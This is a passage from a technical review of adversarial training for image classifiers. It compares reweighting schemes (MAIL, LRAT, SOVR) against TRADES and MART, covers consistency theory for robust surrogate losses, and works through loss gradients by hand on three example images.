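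MAIL has several versions. MAIL-AT multiplies the cross-entropy of standard adversarial training by the weight. MAIL-TRADES applies the weight to the divergence penalty and leaves the cross-entropy on clean images unweighted. All figures below are percentages for ResNet-18, with clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.86 / 44.90 | 93.55 / 46.58 | 60.13 / 24.76 |
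| GAIRAT | 83.22 / 33.35 | 90.47 / 37.00 | 58.43 / 17.54 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 / 44.22 | 93.68 / 41.12 | 60.74 / 22.44 |
| TRADES | 84.00 / 48.10 | 93.65 / 45.74 | 60.73 / 24.90 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 / 50.60 | 89.68 / 49.10 | 60.13 / 24.80 |

MAIL-AT is much more robust than GAIRAT but less robust than standard training on all three data sets. It also shows signs of masking, since its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 6.3 points higher than that of standard training under PGD-100 but 0.7 points lower under AutoAttack. When Kanai and colleagues retrained MAIL with weighted cross-entropy, its AutoAttack accuracy was 39.6%, more than eight points below their standard baseline.

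MAIL-TRADES beats TRADES in robust accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on SVHN, but matches it on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 lower on SVHN, so part of the gain may come from the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On WRN-32-10, it gains half a point under AutoAttack and loses 2.4 points on clean images.

The two versions may also differ because MAIL-AT's settings almost remove many images from training, while those of MAIL-TRADES only shift the emphasis among images. MAIL-AT uses $\gamma = 10$ and $b = -0.5$, which gives a badly misclassified image with a margin of −1 a weight of 0.99. An image exactly on the boundary gets 0.007, and a confidently correct one gets practically zero. MAIL-TRADES uses $\gamma = 2$ and $b = 0$, so its weights range only from 0.88 to 0.12, and every image keeps its full cross-entropy on the clean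 copy.

A test of different weight functions in MAIL-TRADES also suggests that the harm comes from dropping images. A hinge-shaped function, which gives some images no weight, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points under PGD-100 and by 7.2 under AutoAttack. A step function with two values, 0.2 and 0.8, came within 0.3 points of the smooth curve under AutoAttack. Fine differences in weight therefore matter little, which undermines the complaint that the step count has too few values.

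Weighting didn't help MART either. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.40% without weights, 47.20% with probabilistic margins and 46.00% with step counts.

### Local reweighting, with separate weights for each attack

In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that about four fifths of CIFAR-10 training images had GAIRAT weights below 0.2. They also compared the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD with the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW, and many images appeared in only one group. GAIRAT may therefore give little weight to an image that looks safe under the training attack but is vulnerable to another.

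Their method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks each image with both PGD and CW and gives each perturbed copy its own weight. With $q^{(j)}$ for the output under attack $j$, the loss for one image is

$$L_{\mathrm{LRAT}} = -\sum_j w_j \log q^{(j)}_y \;-\; \max\Big(0,\; c - \sum_j w_j\Big)\log p_y, \qquad w_j = 2\sqrt{1 - V_j}$$

For PGD, $V_j$ is the probability of the true class. For CW, it is the margin in probabilities. The second term sets a minimum that returns some weight to the clean image when both attacks leave it safe. The weights fall slowly as $V_j$ rises. A PGD copy with a true-class probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 1.90, and one with a probability of 0.99 still gets 0.20.

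LRAT avoids GAIRAT's low accuracy under AutoAttack but hardly improves on standard adversarial training. On ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy was 48.60% for LRAT, 48.57% for standard adversarial training and 32.57% for GAIRAT. On WRN-32-10 and on SVHN, LRAT was 0.1 to 0.2 points below standard adversarial training. On ResNet-18, LRAT gained 1.9 points under PGD and 0.8 under CW, the two attacks it trains on. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is minor. LRAT also needs a second attack on every image during training.

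In the ablation, the floor raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.80% to 48.60% or 48.90%, depending on whether it used the clean or the PGD copy. With the published setting of $c = 0.1$, however, the floor should apply only when the true class keeps a probability above roughly 0.9995 under attack, which few images are likely to reach. The gain may therefore have another cause.

Gao and colleagues also trained GAIRAT on CW perturbations, and the network was still weak against CW at test time. They conclude that the step-count formula suits only PGD. Their result is also evidence against a mismatch between training and test attacks as the main cause of GAIRAT's weakness, since both were CW here.

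### SOVR, a different loss for hard images

Kanai and colleagues argue that a heavier weight on cross-entropy is an inefficient way to widen a margin. They use a different loss for hard images, the one-versus-the-rest loss (OVR), which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\mathrm{OVR}} = -z_y + \sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{z_i}\big)$$

For the perturbed image with logits 1, 1.5 and 0, this loss is 2.71, compared with a cross-entropy of 1.10. It is never smaller than cross-entropy, and for random logits over ten classes it is about four times as large.

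Its main advantage appears when margins are already fairly wide. Kanai and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which training directly updates the logits of one image, which start at zero. Let $C$ be the number of classes, $w$ the loss weight and $t$ the training time.

1. Under cross-entropy, the push on a wide margin $m$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-m}$. The margin therefore grows at a rate of about $C w e^{-m}$, which gives $m \approx \log(C w t)$.
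2. Under OVR, the derivative for each logit depends on that logit alone. The true logit rises as $\log(wt)$, and every wrong logit falls at the same pace, so $m \approx 2\log(wt)$.

The weight appears only inside the logarithm, so making it ten times larger adds about 2.3 to the cross-entropy margin, however long training lasts. The OVR margin eventually approaches twice the cross-entropy margin for any choice of weights. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ratio of the OVR margin to the cross-entropy margin was 1.87 at the last epoch.

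Wider output margins alone don't make a network more robust. But when Kanai and colleagues compared margins with slopes, the new method also left fewer images at risk than standard training did.

The method, switching one-versus-the-rest loss (SOVR), sorts each batch by output margin under attack. It applies OVR, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, to the images with the smallest margins and ordinary cross-entropy to the others, so easy images keep their full loss. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, OVR covers 40% of each batch, with $\lambda = 0.4$. Covering more images widened the margins further but also increased the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 40%. SOVR adds negligible computation because it needs no additional attack.

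TSOVR is TRADES with SOVR in place of the cross-entropy on clean images. The next table also includes entropy-weighted adversarial training (EWAT), which gives every image a weight of at least 1, and more if its prediction is uncertain. Each cell shows clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | SVHN, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
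|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.6 / 48.0 | 85.6 / 51.9 | 89.8 / 45.6 | 53.0 / 23.7 |
| GAIRAT | 78.7 / 37.7 | 83.0 / 41.8 | 89.9 / 37.6 | 52.0 / 19.8 |
| MAIL | 79.5 / 39.6 | 82.2 / 43.3 | 89.4 / 41.2 | 46.5 / 16.7 |
| EWAT | 82.8 / 48.2 | 86.0 / 51.6 | 90.2 / 47.6 | 54.2 / 23.5 |
| SOVR | 81.9 / 49.4 | 85.0 / 53.1 | 90.0 / 48.5 | 52.1 / 24.3 |
| TRADES | 82.5 / 48.8 | 84.2 / 52.9 | 88.7 / 49.4 | 53.8 / 23.2 |
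| TSOVR | 81.4 / 49.8 | 83.1 / 53.3 | 88.5 / 49.9 | 51.6 / 24.6 |

SOVR beats standard training by 0.6 to 2.9 points under AutoAttack, with nearly the same clean accuracy. It is roughly as robust as TRADES, ahead on three of the four tests and behind on SVHN. TSOVR is the most robust method in every column, but it leads TRADES by only 0.4 to 1.4 points and loses some clean accuracy. Kanai and colleagues chose separate settings for each data set and network and picked checkpoints by PGD accuracy on the test set, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

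SOVR still outperforms cross-entropy when both are used with stronger training methods. With adversarial weight perturbation on WRN-34-10, SOVR reached 56.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 55.0% for cross-entropy. With a million generated training images on WRN-28-10, SOVR reached 60.9% and cross-entropy 59.3%.

It is less clear that the gain depends on singling out hard images. Sweeping the share of each batch that gets the new loss changes both how many images get it and which ones, so the sweep can't separate the two effects. The best result with weight perturbation, 56.4%, came from TSOVR with OVR applied to the whole batch. That run didn't distinguish hard images from easy ones, so its advantage over TRADES must have come from the change of loss.

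## Losses derived from consistency theory

The losses in the previous sections come from upper bounds, heuristics and experiments, which do not establish whether the classifier with the lowest loss also has the lowest robust error. The TRADES theorem, for instance, gives an upper bound on robust error, but a classifier can minimise the bound without minimising the error itself. Consistency theory studies when minimising a loss also minimises robust error. Its results for commonly used losses are mostly negative, and they led to two new losses that beat TRADES by about half a point on CIFAR-10.

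### Consistency, H-consistency and calibration

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all linear classifiers or all settings of one network's weights. For a surrogate loss $L$, write $R_L(f)$ for the average loss of classifier $f$ and $R_L^*(\mathcal{H})$ for the lowest average in $\mathcal{H}$. The loss is $\mathcal{H}$-consistent if, for every data distribution and every sequence of classifiers $f_1, f_2, \dots$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

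$$R_L(f_n) \to R_L^*(\mathcal{H}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f_n) \to R_{\mathrm{rob}}^*(\mathcal{H})$$

If a loss is $\mathcal{H}$-consistent, driving it to its minimum over the hypothesis set $\mathcal{H}$ also drives the robust error to its minimum over $\mathcal{H}$. The older notion of Bayes-consistency is the special case in which $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible function. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) argues that this case is irrelevant to training with a restricted hypothesis set.

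Calibration is the same requirement for one input at a time. Take two classes and an input $x$ whose label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$. The average loss there is

$$C_L(f, x) = \eta\,L(f, x, +1) + (1-\eta)\,L(f, x, -1)$$

The loss is calibrated if, for every $x$ and every $\eta$, a classifier whose average loss at $x$ is close enough to the minimum also has robust error at $x$ close to the minimum. Calibration is easier to check than consistency, so proofs usually start with it.

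In ordinary classification with all functions allowed, calibration and consistency are equivalent. Under attack, calibration is necessary for $\mathcal{H}$-consistency but doesn't guarantee it, because the robust error at one input depends on the scores at every input within the budget. The best choices for neighbouring inputs can therefore conflict. In the striped toy distribution from the TRADES paper, some classifier is robustly correct at any given point, but no classifier is robustly correct at all of them. The minimisability gap measures this kind of conflict:

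$$M_L(\mathcal{H}) = R_L^*(\mathcal{H}) - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{f \in \mathcal{H}} C_L(f, x)\Big]$$

It is the lowest average loss of any single classifier, minus the average that would result from picking a new classifier for each input.

Consistency describes only the limit, while an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound also bounds the excess error for a given excess loss. For cross-entropy on clean images, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) prove in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* that the excess error is at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$ when the minimizability gaps vanish.

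### Why convex losses fail at ambiguous inputs

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, studied linear classifiers with unit-length weight vectors, under perturbations of $\ell_2$ norm at most $\epsilon$. The score $f(x)$ is then the signed distance to the decision boundary, so an attack succeeds exactly when $yf(x) \le \epsilon$. They proved that no convex loss $\phi(yf(x))$ is calibrated for the robust error.

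An input whose label is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$ ($\eta = 1/2$) shows why. With an attack budget of 0.5, a score between −0.5 and 0.5 lets the attacker cause an error under either label, so the robust error is 1. At a score of 1, an error occurs only when the label is $-1$, so the robust error is 1/2. A good loss must therefore be lower at a score of 1 than at a score of 0. The table gives averages over the two labels.

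| Score | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic loss (natural log) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Ramp loss, shifted by 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The average hinge loss is the same at all three scores, and the average logistic loss is lowest at 0, the worst score for robustness. Every convex loss has this fault, because convexity means that the average of $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(-s)$ is never below $\phi(0)$. The ramp loss in the last row is $\min\{1, \max\{0, (1.6 - yf(x))/2\}\}$. It levels off at 1, so it isn't convex, and its average falls once the score is far enough from the boundary. Non-convexity alone isn't enough, because without the shift, the ramp loss averages exactly 1/2 at all three scores.

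Standard adversarial training applies its loss to the worst perturbed input, which might seem to avoid the problem. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, proved that it doesn't, for sets of classifiers that include small neural networks. Let $a$ be the lowest score within the budget around $x$ and $b$ the highest, and let $\phi$ be convex and non-increasing. At a coin-flip input the average worst-case loss satisfies

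$$\tfrac12\phi(a) + \tfrac12\phi(-b) \;\ge\; \phi\Big(\frac{a-b}{2}\Big) \;\ge\; \phi(0)$$

The first step uses convexity, and the second holds because $a \le b$. A classifier that returns a score of 0 everywhere attains this minimum, but its robust error at $x$ is 1, while a classifier that always answers $+1$ has a robust error of 1/2 there.

How much this matters depends on how many inputs are ambiguous. If the label is $+1$ with probability 0.9, the average logistic loss falls from 0.69 at a score of 0 to 0.41 at a score of 1, so reducing the loss moves the score toward the more likely label. Bao and colleagues gave precise conditions in a later corrigendum. For linear classifiers, the hinge loss is calibrated if the probability of the more likely label always exceeds 1/2 by at least some fixed amount. The logistic loss is calibrated if that amount exceeds $\tfrac12\tanh(\epsilon/2)$,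 so with a budget of 0.1 the more likely label needs a probability of only about 0.525. Most photographs in CIFAR-10 presumably meet such a condition easily, so the coin-flip example is a weak explanation for low robust accuracy there.

The experiments by Bao and colleagues give mixed support for using calibration to choose a loss. On a synthetic problem with flipped labels near the boundary, the best linear classifier under a shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of points vulnerable to attack, compared with 10.4% under the hinge loss. They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digit 0 from each of the other nine digits in MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 and losses shifted by 0.5. Robust error over the nine tasks averaged 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge loss, 13.0% for the sigmoid loss and 28.6% for the logistic loss. They interpret these results as favoring non-convex losses.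 But by their own corrected condition, the ramp loss is calibrated at that budget only with a shift between 0.9 and 1.1, so the sigmoid loss is the only calibrated loss of the four. The hinge loss had lower robust error than the sigmoid loss on seven of the nine tasks.

### Calibrated losses can fail too

Bao and colleagues claimed that their calibrated losses were also consistent, but withdrew the claim in the corrigendum after Awasthi, Frank and colleagues disproved it. The counterexample is a distribution on the unit disk in which a linear classifier generates the labels and noise flips them with a different probability on each side of its boundary. This classifier still has the lowest robust error among linear classifiers, but a classifier far from it has the lowest surrogate loss. Such a distribution exists for every continuous margin loss, convex or not. If the loss is non-increasing,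 one also exists when the loss is evaluated on the input the attacker chooses. None of these losses is therefore consistent for linear classifiers without assumptions about the data.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, likewise show that no convex surrogate is consistent or calibrated in the adversarial setting, and that the problem can't be analysed one input at a time. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) relates consistency on a particular distribution to whether only one classifier minimises the robust error. The coin-flip example fits this pattern, because always answering $+1$ and always answering $-1$ are equally good, and a convex loss is lowest at a score halfway between them.

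Positive results need stronger assumptions. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues prove consistency for the ramp loss with linear classifiers if some classifier in the set has zero robust error and the loss attains its own minimum within the set.

### Smooth adversarial losses

The ramp loss has theoretical support but is hard to optimise, because its gradient is zero for badly misclassified images. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore start from a margin loss at the worst perturbed input and bound it by something easier to train with. For two classes, let $\Phi$ be a non-increasing loss whose slope never exceeds $\nu$ in size. Then

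$$\max_{x'} \Phi\big(yf(x')\big) \;\le\; \Phi\big(yf(x)\big) + \nu\,\Big(yf(x) - \min_{x'} yf(x')\Big)$$

The attack lowers the score of the true class by the amount in the large brackets, and the loss can rise by at most $\nu$ times that amount. The right-hand side combines a loss on the clean input with a penalty on the change in score, the same division as in TRADES.

Mao and colleagues extend this to a family that includes cross-entropy, under the name adversarial comp-sum losses. Let $\Delta_{yi} = z_y - z_i$ be the clean score differences between the true class and each other class, and $\Delta'_{yi}$ the perturbed ones. With $n$ classes and the ramp $\Phi_\rho(u) = \min\{1, \max\{0, 1 - u/\rho\}\}$, the starting point is

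$$L_{\mathrm{sup}} = \max_{x'}\, \Phi^\tau\Big(\sum_{i \ne y} \Phi_\rho(\Delta'_{yi})\Big), \qquad \Phi^\tau(u) = \frac{(1+u)^{1-\tau} - 1}{1-\tau}$$

and $\Phi^1(u) = \log(1+u)$. The derivation has four steps:

1. Write $L_{\mathrm{sup}}$ as the same loss on the clean input plus the increase that the attack causes.
2. The slope of $\Phi^\tau$ is at most 1, so the increase is no larger than the total change in the $n-1$ ramp terms.
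3. The slope of each ramp is at most $1/\rho$ in size, and a sum of $n-1$ absolute values is at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ times their Euclidean length. The increase is therefore at most $\sqrt{n-1}/\rho$ times the length of the vector of changes in score differences.
4. On the clean input, replace $\Phi_\rho(u)$ by $e^{-u/\rho}$, which is never smaller.

The result is

$$L_{\mathrm{smooth}} = \Phi^\tau\Big(\sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\Delta_{yi}/\rho}\Big) + \nu \max_{x'} \sqrt{\sum_{i \ne y} (\Delta'_{yi} - \Delta_{yi})^2}\,, \qquad \nu \ge \frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{\rho}$$

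With $\tau = \rho = 1$, the first term is $-\log p_y$, the cross-entropy on the clean image, so this loss differs from TRADES only in its penalty.

For the image with logits 2, 1 and 0 before the attack and 1, 1.5 and 0 after it, the score differences fall from 1 and 2 to −0.5 and 1. The new term is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1^2} = 1.80$, and the KL divergence is 0.24. The KL divergence gives little weight to changes between classes with small probabilities, while the new term weights changes in all the score differences equally. For the harmless two-class fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.70, the new term is 3.75 and the KL divergence is 0.31. The new term is about twice as large for this harmless change as for the successful attack, while the KL divergence is 1.3 times as large. The new term also requires the label, so unlike the KL penalty, it can't be used on unlabelled images.

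Of the losses in the earlier sections, the most similar is the improved KL loss with all its weights set to 1, which penalises squared changes in the differences between all pairs of classes. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues also squared the Euclidean norm in their experiments, which they justify with a Lagrange argument that assumes a convex loss. Squaring a norm below 1 makes it smaller, so the inequality above no longer guarantees an upper bound.

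### The guarantee and its assumptions

For the loss at the worst perturbed input, Mao and colleagues prove an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound of the form

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - R_{\mathrm{rob}}^*(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; c\,\big[R_{\mathrm{sup}}(f) - R_{\mathrm{sup}}^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_{\mathrm{sup}}(\mathcal{H})\big] - M_{\mathrm{rob}}(\mathcal{H})$$

The set $\mathcal{H}$ must treat all classes alike. For each input, it must also contain a classifier whose scores stay at least $\rho$ apart, and in the same order, under every perturbation within the budget. Neural networks satisfy both conditions for a suitable $\rho$. The more demanding assumption is that the minimisability gaps vanish, for example because some network has zero robust error and the surrogate satisfies a further condition. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues consider this realistic, since a network can reach 100% robust accuracy when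 trained on the training and test images together.

The published constant, $c = \Phi^\tau(1)$, appears to be inverted. With two classes and $\tau = 1$, a classifier that the attack always barely defeats has a robust error of 1 and a loss of $\log 2 = 0.69$. If another classifier solves the same problem perfectly, the published constant would cap that error at 0.48. Using the reciprocal, 1.44, removes the contradiction.

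A more important limitation is that researchers train with $L_{\mathrm{smooth}}$, for which the guarantee is weaker. The corollary replaces $R_{\mathrm{sup}}(f)$ with $R_{\mathrm{smooth}}(f)$ but still subtracts $R_{\mathrm{sup}}^*$, the minimum of the original loss, so the right-hand side can stay well above zero even after perfect training. This matters in the coin-flip example, where the clean term is convex in the scores and the penalty is zero for a classifier that returns 0 everywhere, so that classifier also minimises the smooth loss. The smooth loss is easier to optimise than the ramp loss because it gives up the property that made the ramp loss calibrated.

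The new loss also has no advantage when zero robust error is achievable. If a network classifies every image correctly under all perturbations within the budget, multiplying its logits by a growing constant drives the cross-entropy on perturbed images to zero. Every robust error contributes at least 0.69 to the cross-entropy, so an average loss near zero means a robust error near zero. Standard adversarial training is therefore consistent in this case, provided the network can scale its logits freely, and a similar argument applies to TRADES. Scaling alone doesn't drive the smooth loss to zero, because the penalty grows in proportion. The network's score differences must also be nearly constant around each image.

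Awasthi, Mao and colleagues prove that TRADES can fail in a problem with zero robust error where a smooth loss succeeds, but their theorem gives little reason to expect the smooth penalty to have an advantage in a deep network. The theorem concerns linear classifiers with weights of length 1, which can't scale their scores. An attack always lowers such a classifier's score by exactly $\epsilon$, so the smooth penalty is constant and has no effect on training. The smooth loss in the theorem also uses the ramp itself as its clean term, while the experiments use logistic or exponential losses. The theorem therefore shows an advantage of the ramp loss over the logistic loss for these linear classifiers.

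The experiments also depart from the theory in their choice of $\nu$. With ten classes and $\rho = 1$, the derivation requires $\nu \ge 3$, but Mao and colleagues set $\nu = 1$. At that value, the smooth loss can be smaller than the loss it should bound from above. For example, if $\tau = 0.4$ and an attack reduces all nine score differences from 0.3 to 0, the smooth loss is 4.89 and the loss it should bound is 4.97.

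### Results against TRADES

Both papers use the training recipe of Gowal and colleagues, with wide residual networks, a 10-step attack, weight averaging and early stopping on 1,024 held-out images. Training ran for 400 epochs with the comp-sum loss, at $\tau = 0.4$, and for 800 epochs with the earlier smooth loss, PSAL. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in percent and averaged over three runs.

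| Data and network | TRADES | PSAL | Comp-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 / 55.19 | 86.07 / 55.66 | 84.50 / 55.79 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 / 56.70 | 86.71 / 57.13 | 85.59 / 57.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 / 57.05 | 86.63 / 57.46 | 86.16 / 57.77 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 / 29.93 | 62.25 / 30.63 | 63.10 / 31.05 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 / 57.84 | 94.31 / 58.08 | 93.98 / 58.13 |

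On the smallest network, the comp-sum loss beats TRADES by 0.60 points under AutoAttack, or about 60 of the 10,000 test images. The standard deviations over three runs are 0.06 for the comp-sum loss and 0.23 for TRADES, so the true difference is very roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points. The 0.17-point gain in clean accuracy is well within the noise. This comparison alone is weak evidence of any improvement, but both new losses beat TRADES in all five rows, so a small gain in robustness is probably real. PSAL's gains in clean accuracy, 1.3 to 1.7 points, are larger and more consistent than its gains in robustness.

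Evaluating with weaker attacks overestimates the comp-sum loss's gain. On the smallest network, the loss leads by 1.36 points under a 40-step PGD attack on the margin, more than twice its lead under AutoAttack. On SVHN, its lead falls from 1.96 points under the PGD attack to 0.29 under AutoAttack.

Even if real, a gain of half a point is weak evidence for the theory. The new losses change the penalty, and a simpler explanation is that unweighted differences in logits make a better penalty than the KL divergence. Cui and colleagues gained 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 from a similar change, without appealing to consistency. A sharper test would compare $\nu = 1$ with $\nu = 3$, or vary the share of ambiguous labels, since the theory makes predictions about these conditions. Mao and colleagues report that other common values of $\tau$, including 1, give similar results, so the choice of loss within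 the family hardly matters.

Consistency also does not address poor generalisation, because it describes what happens when training minimises the average loss over the whole distribution. If a network can robustly fit the training and test images together, as Awasthi, Mao and colleagues say, then its low robust accuracy on unseen images comes mostly from poor generalisation. Mao and colleagues also name generalisation as a key remaining issue.

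In Mao and colleagues' experiments on clean images, the form of a bound was a poor guide to accuracy. In their family of losses, $\tau = 2$ gives the mean absolute error, $1 - p_y$. Its bound is linear in the excess loss, and so tighter near zero than the square-root bound for cross-entropy. With ordinary training on CIFAR-100, however, mean absolute error reached 8.99% accuracy and cross-entropy 70.93%. They attribute this to a constant that grows with the number of classes and to the difficulty of optimising the loss.

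## The same predictions under each loss

Consistency theory describes the result of training if the loss reaches its minimum, while the gradient shows which images influence each step and in which direction the loss pushes their logits. Three invented images, each with three possible classes, are enough to compare the main losses by hand. The first class is the true one for every image.

| Image | Clean output $p$ | Perturbed output $q$ | Prediction |
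|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | Right before and after the attack |
| B | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | Right before, wrong after |
| C | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | Wrong before and after |

The comparison holds $q$ fixed, although each method would find its own perturbation. Standard adversarial training and MART search for the perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy, and TRADES searches for the one that maximizes divergence. The comparison therefore covers only the weight updates.

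### Loss values and margin weights

For image B, standard adversarial training gives a loss of $-\log 0.30 = 1.20$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.093, so TRADES with $\beta = 6$ gives $0.69 + 6 \times 0.093 = 1.25$. MART with $\lambda = 5$ sums the cross-entropy, the margin term and the weighted penalty, which gives $1.20 + 0.92 + 5 \times 0.093 \times 0.5 = 2.35$.

| Loss | A | B | C |
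|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.51 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| MART, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.98 | 2.35 | 4.09 |

Standard training and MART rank the images by how badly the network does on them under attack. TRADES gives A a higher loss than B because the attack moved A's output further, even though it failed on A and succeeded on B. The divergence is 0.227 for A, 0.093 for B and 0.045 for C. The penalty makes up 93% of the TRADES loss on A and 14% on C.

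Weighting by the output margin reverses that preference. The next table shows the two MAIL settings, with the weights scaled to average 1 over the three images.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin under attack, in probabilities | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| MAIL-AT weight | 0.001 | 0.36 | 2.64 |
| MAIL-TRADES weight | 0.59 | 1.07 | 1.34 |

GAIRAT would also give C the full weight and A almost none, but B's weight would depend on the step at which PGD first succeeded. MMA would train on the clean copy of C, with a loss of 1.61. For A and B it would search for the decision boundary, but the outputs in the table don't show where that is.

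### Gradients on the perturbed logits

The gradient of the loss, not its value, determines how strongly an image influences training. One derivation gives the gradient for both cross-entropy and the KL penalty. Let $t$ be any fixed target distribution and $z'$ the perturbed logits.

1. The softmax has the derivative $\partial q_j / \partial z'_i = q_j(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - q_i)$.
2. The derivative of $-\sum_j t_j \log q_j$ is therefore $-\sum_j t_j(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - q_i)$.
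3. The targets add up to one, so this equals $q_i - t_i$.

With the label as the target, the gradient with respect to $z'$ is $q$ minus the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. With $p$ as the target, the gradient is $q - p$, since $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ differs from $-\sum_j p_j \log q_j$ only by a term that doesn't depend on $z'$. TRADES multiplies this gradient by $\beta$.

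MART adds the margin term. If $k$ is the strongest wrong class, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z'_i}\big[-\log(1-q_k)\big] = \begin{cases} q_k & \text{if } i = k \\ -\dfrac{q_k\,q_i}{1-q_k} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The full MART gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is the sum of the cross-entropy gradient, this term, and $\lambda(1-p_y)(q-p)$. As before, a negative entry means that gradient descent raises that logit.

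| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10) | (−0.70, 0.60, 0.10) | (−0.90, 0.80, 0.10) |
| TRADES | (−1.80, 1.38, 0.42) | (−1.20, 1.20, 0) | (−0.60, 0.60, 0) |
| MART | (−0.81, 0.72, 0.09) | (−1.65, 1.70, −0.05) | (−1.70, 2.00, −0.30) |

The size of the push on the true class gives a simple measure of effort. Dividing each image's push by the total over the three images removes differences in overall scale. (The MAIL-TRADES row takes the penalty to be $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$.)

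| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| TRADES | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| MART | 19% | 40% | 41% |
| MAIL-AT | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Half of the total push in TRADES goes to the image that is already safe and a sixth to the one the network gets wrong, because the push from the penalty is limited. If the attack lowers the true class's probability, the penalty's push on that class is $\beta(p_y - q_y)$, which is at most $\beta p_y$. For a badly misclassified image with $p_y = 0.05$, that is at most 0.30 at $\beta = 6$, however strong the attack. Standard training gives the same image a push of at least 0.95.

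MART divides its training signal among A, B and C almost exactly as standard training does. Its penalty has a weight of 0.5 on A, 2.5 on B and 4.0 on C, but the attack changes C's output less than B's. The penalty's push on the true class is therefore largest for B, at 0.50, compared with 0.40 for C and 0.15 for A. In this example, most of MART's emphasis on misclassified images comes from cross-entropy, which already gives them more weight.

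Under MAIL-AT, A has almost no effect on training. The MAIL weights are gentler when applied to TRADES, and they shift some of the training effort from A to the other two images without giving C the largest share.

### Gradients on the clean logits

The KL penalty also acts on the clean output. The pairwise formula from Cui and colleagues simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_i} = p_i\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

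because the gap between two logits is the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. TRADES adds $p$ minus the one-hot label from its clean cross-entropy. The table gives the derivatives for the true class's clean logit.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 6$ | +0.96 | +1.25 | +0.78 |
| TRADES total | +0.86 | +0.75 | −0.02 |

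On A and B, the penalty outweighs the cross-entropy and pushes the clean output away from the right answer. On C, the two nearly cancel, so TRADES does little to correct the clean prediction directly. At any $\beta$ above about 6.2, it would push down the clean logit for the right answer on C.

Standard adversarial training has no gradient on the clean logits. MART's derivatives for the same logit are −0.02, +0.41 and +0.48 on A, B and C. Raising $p_y$ would reduce the weight on MART's penalty, but on B and C it would also increase the divergence. The second effect is larger, so minimizing the loss pushes the logit down on those two examples. MART has no clean cross-entropy term to counter this push, so it relies on what the network learns from perturbed copies.

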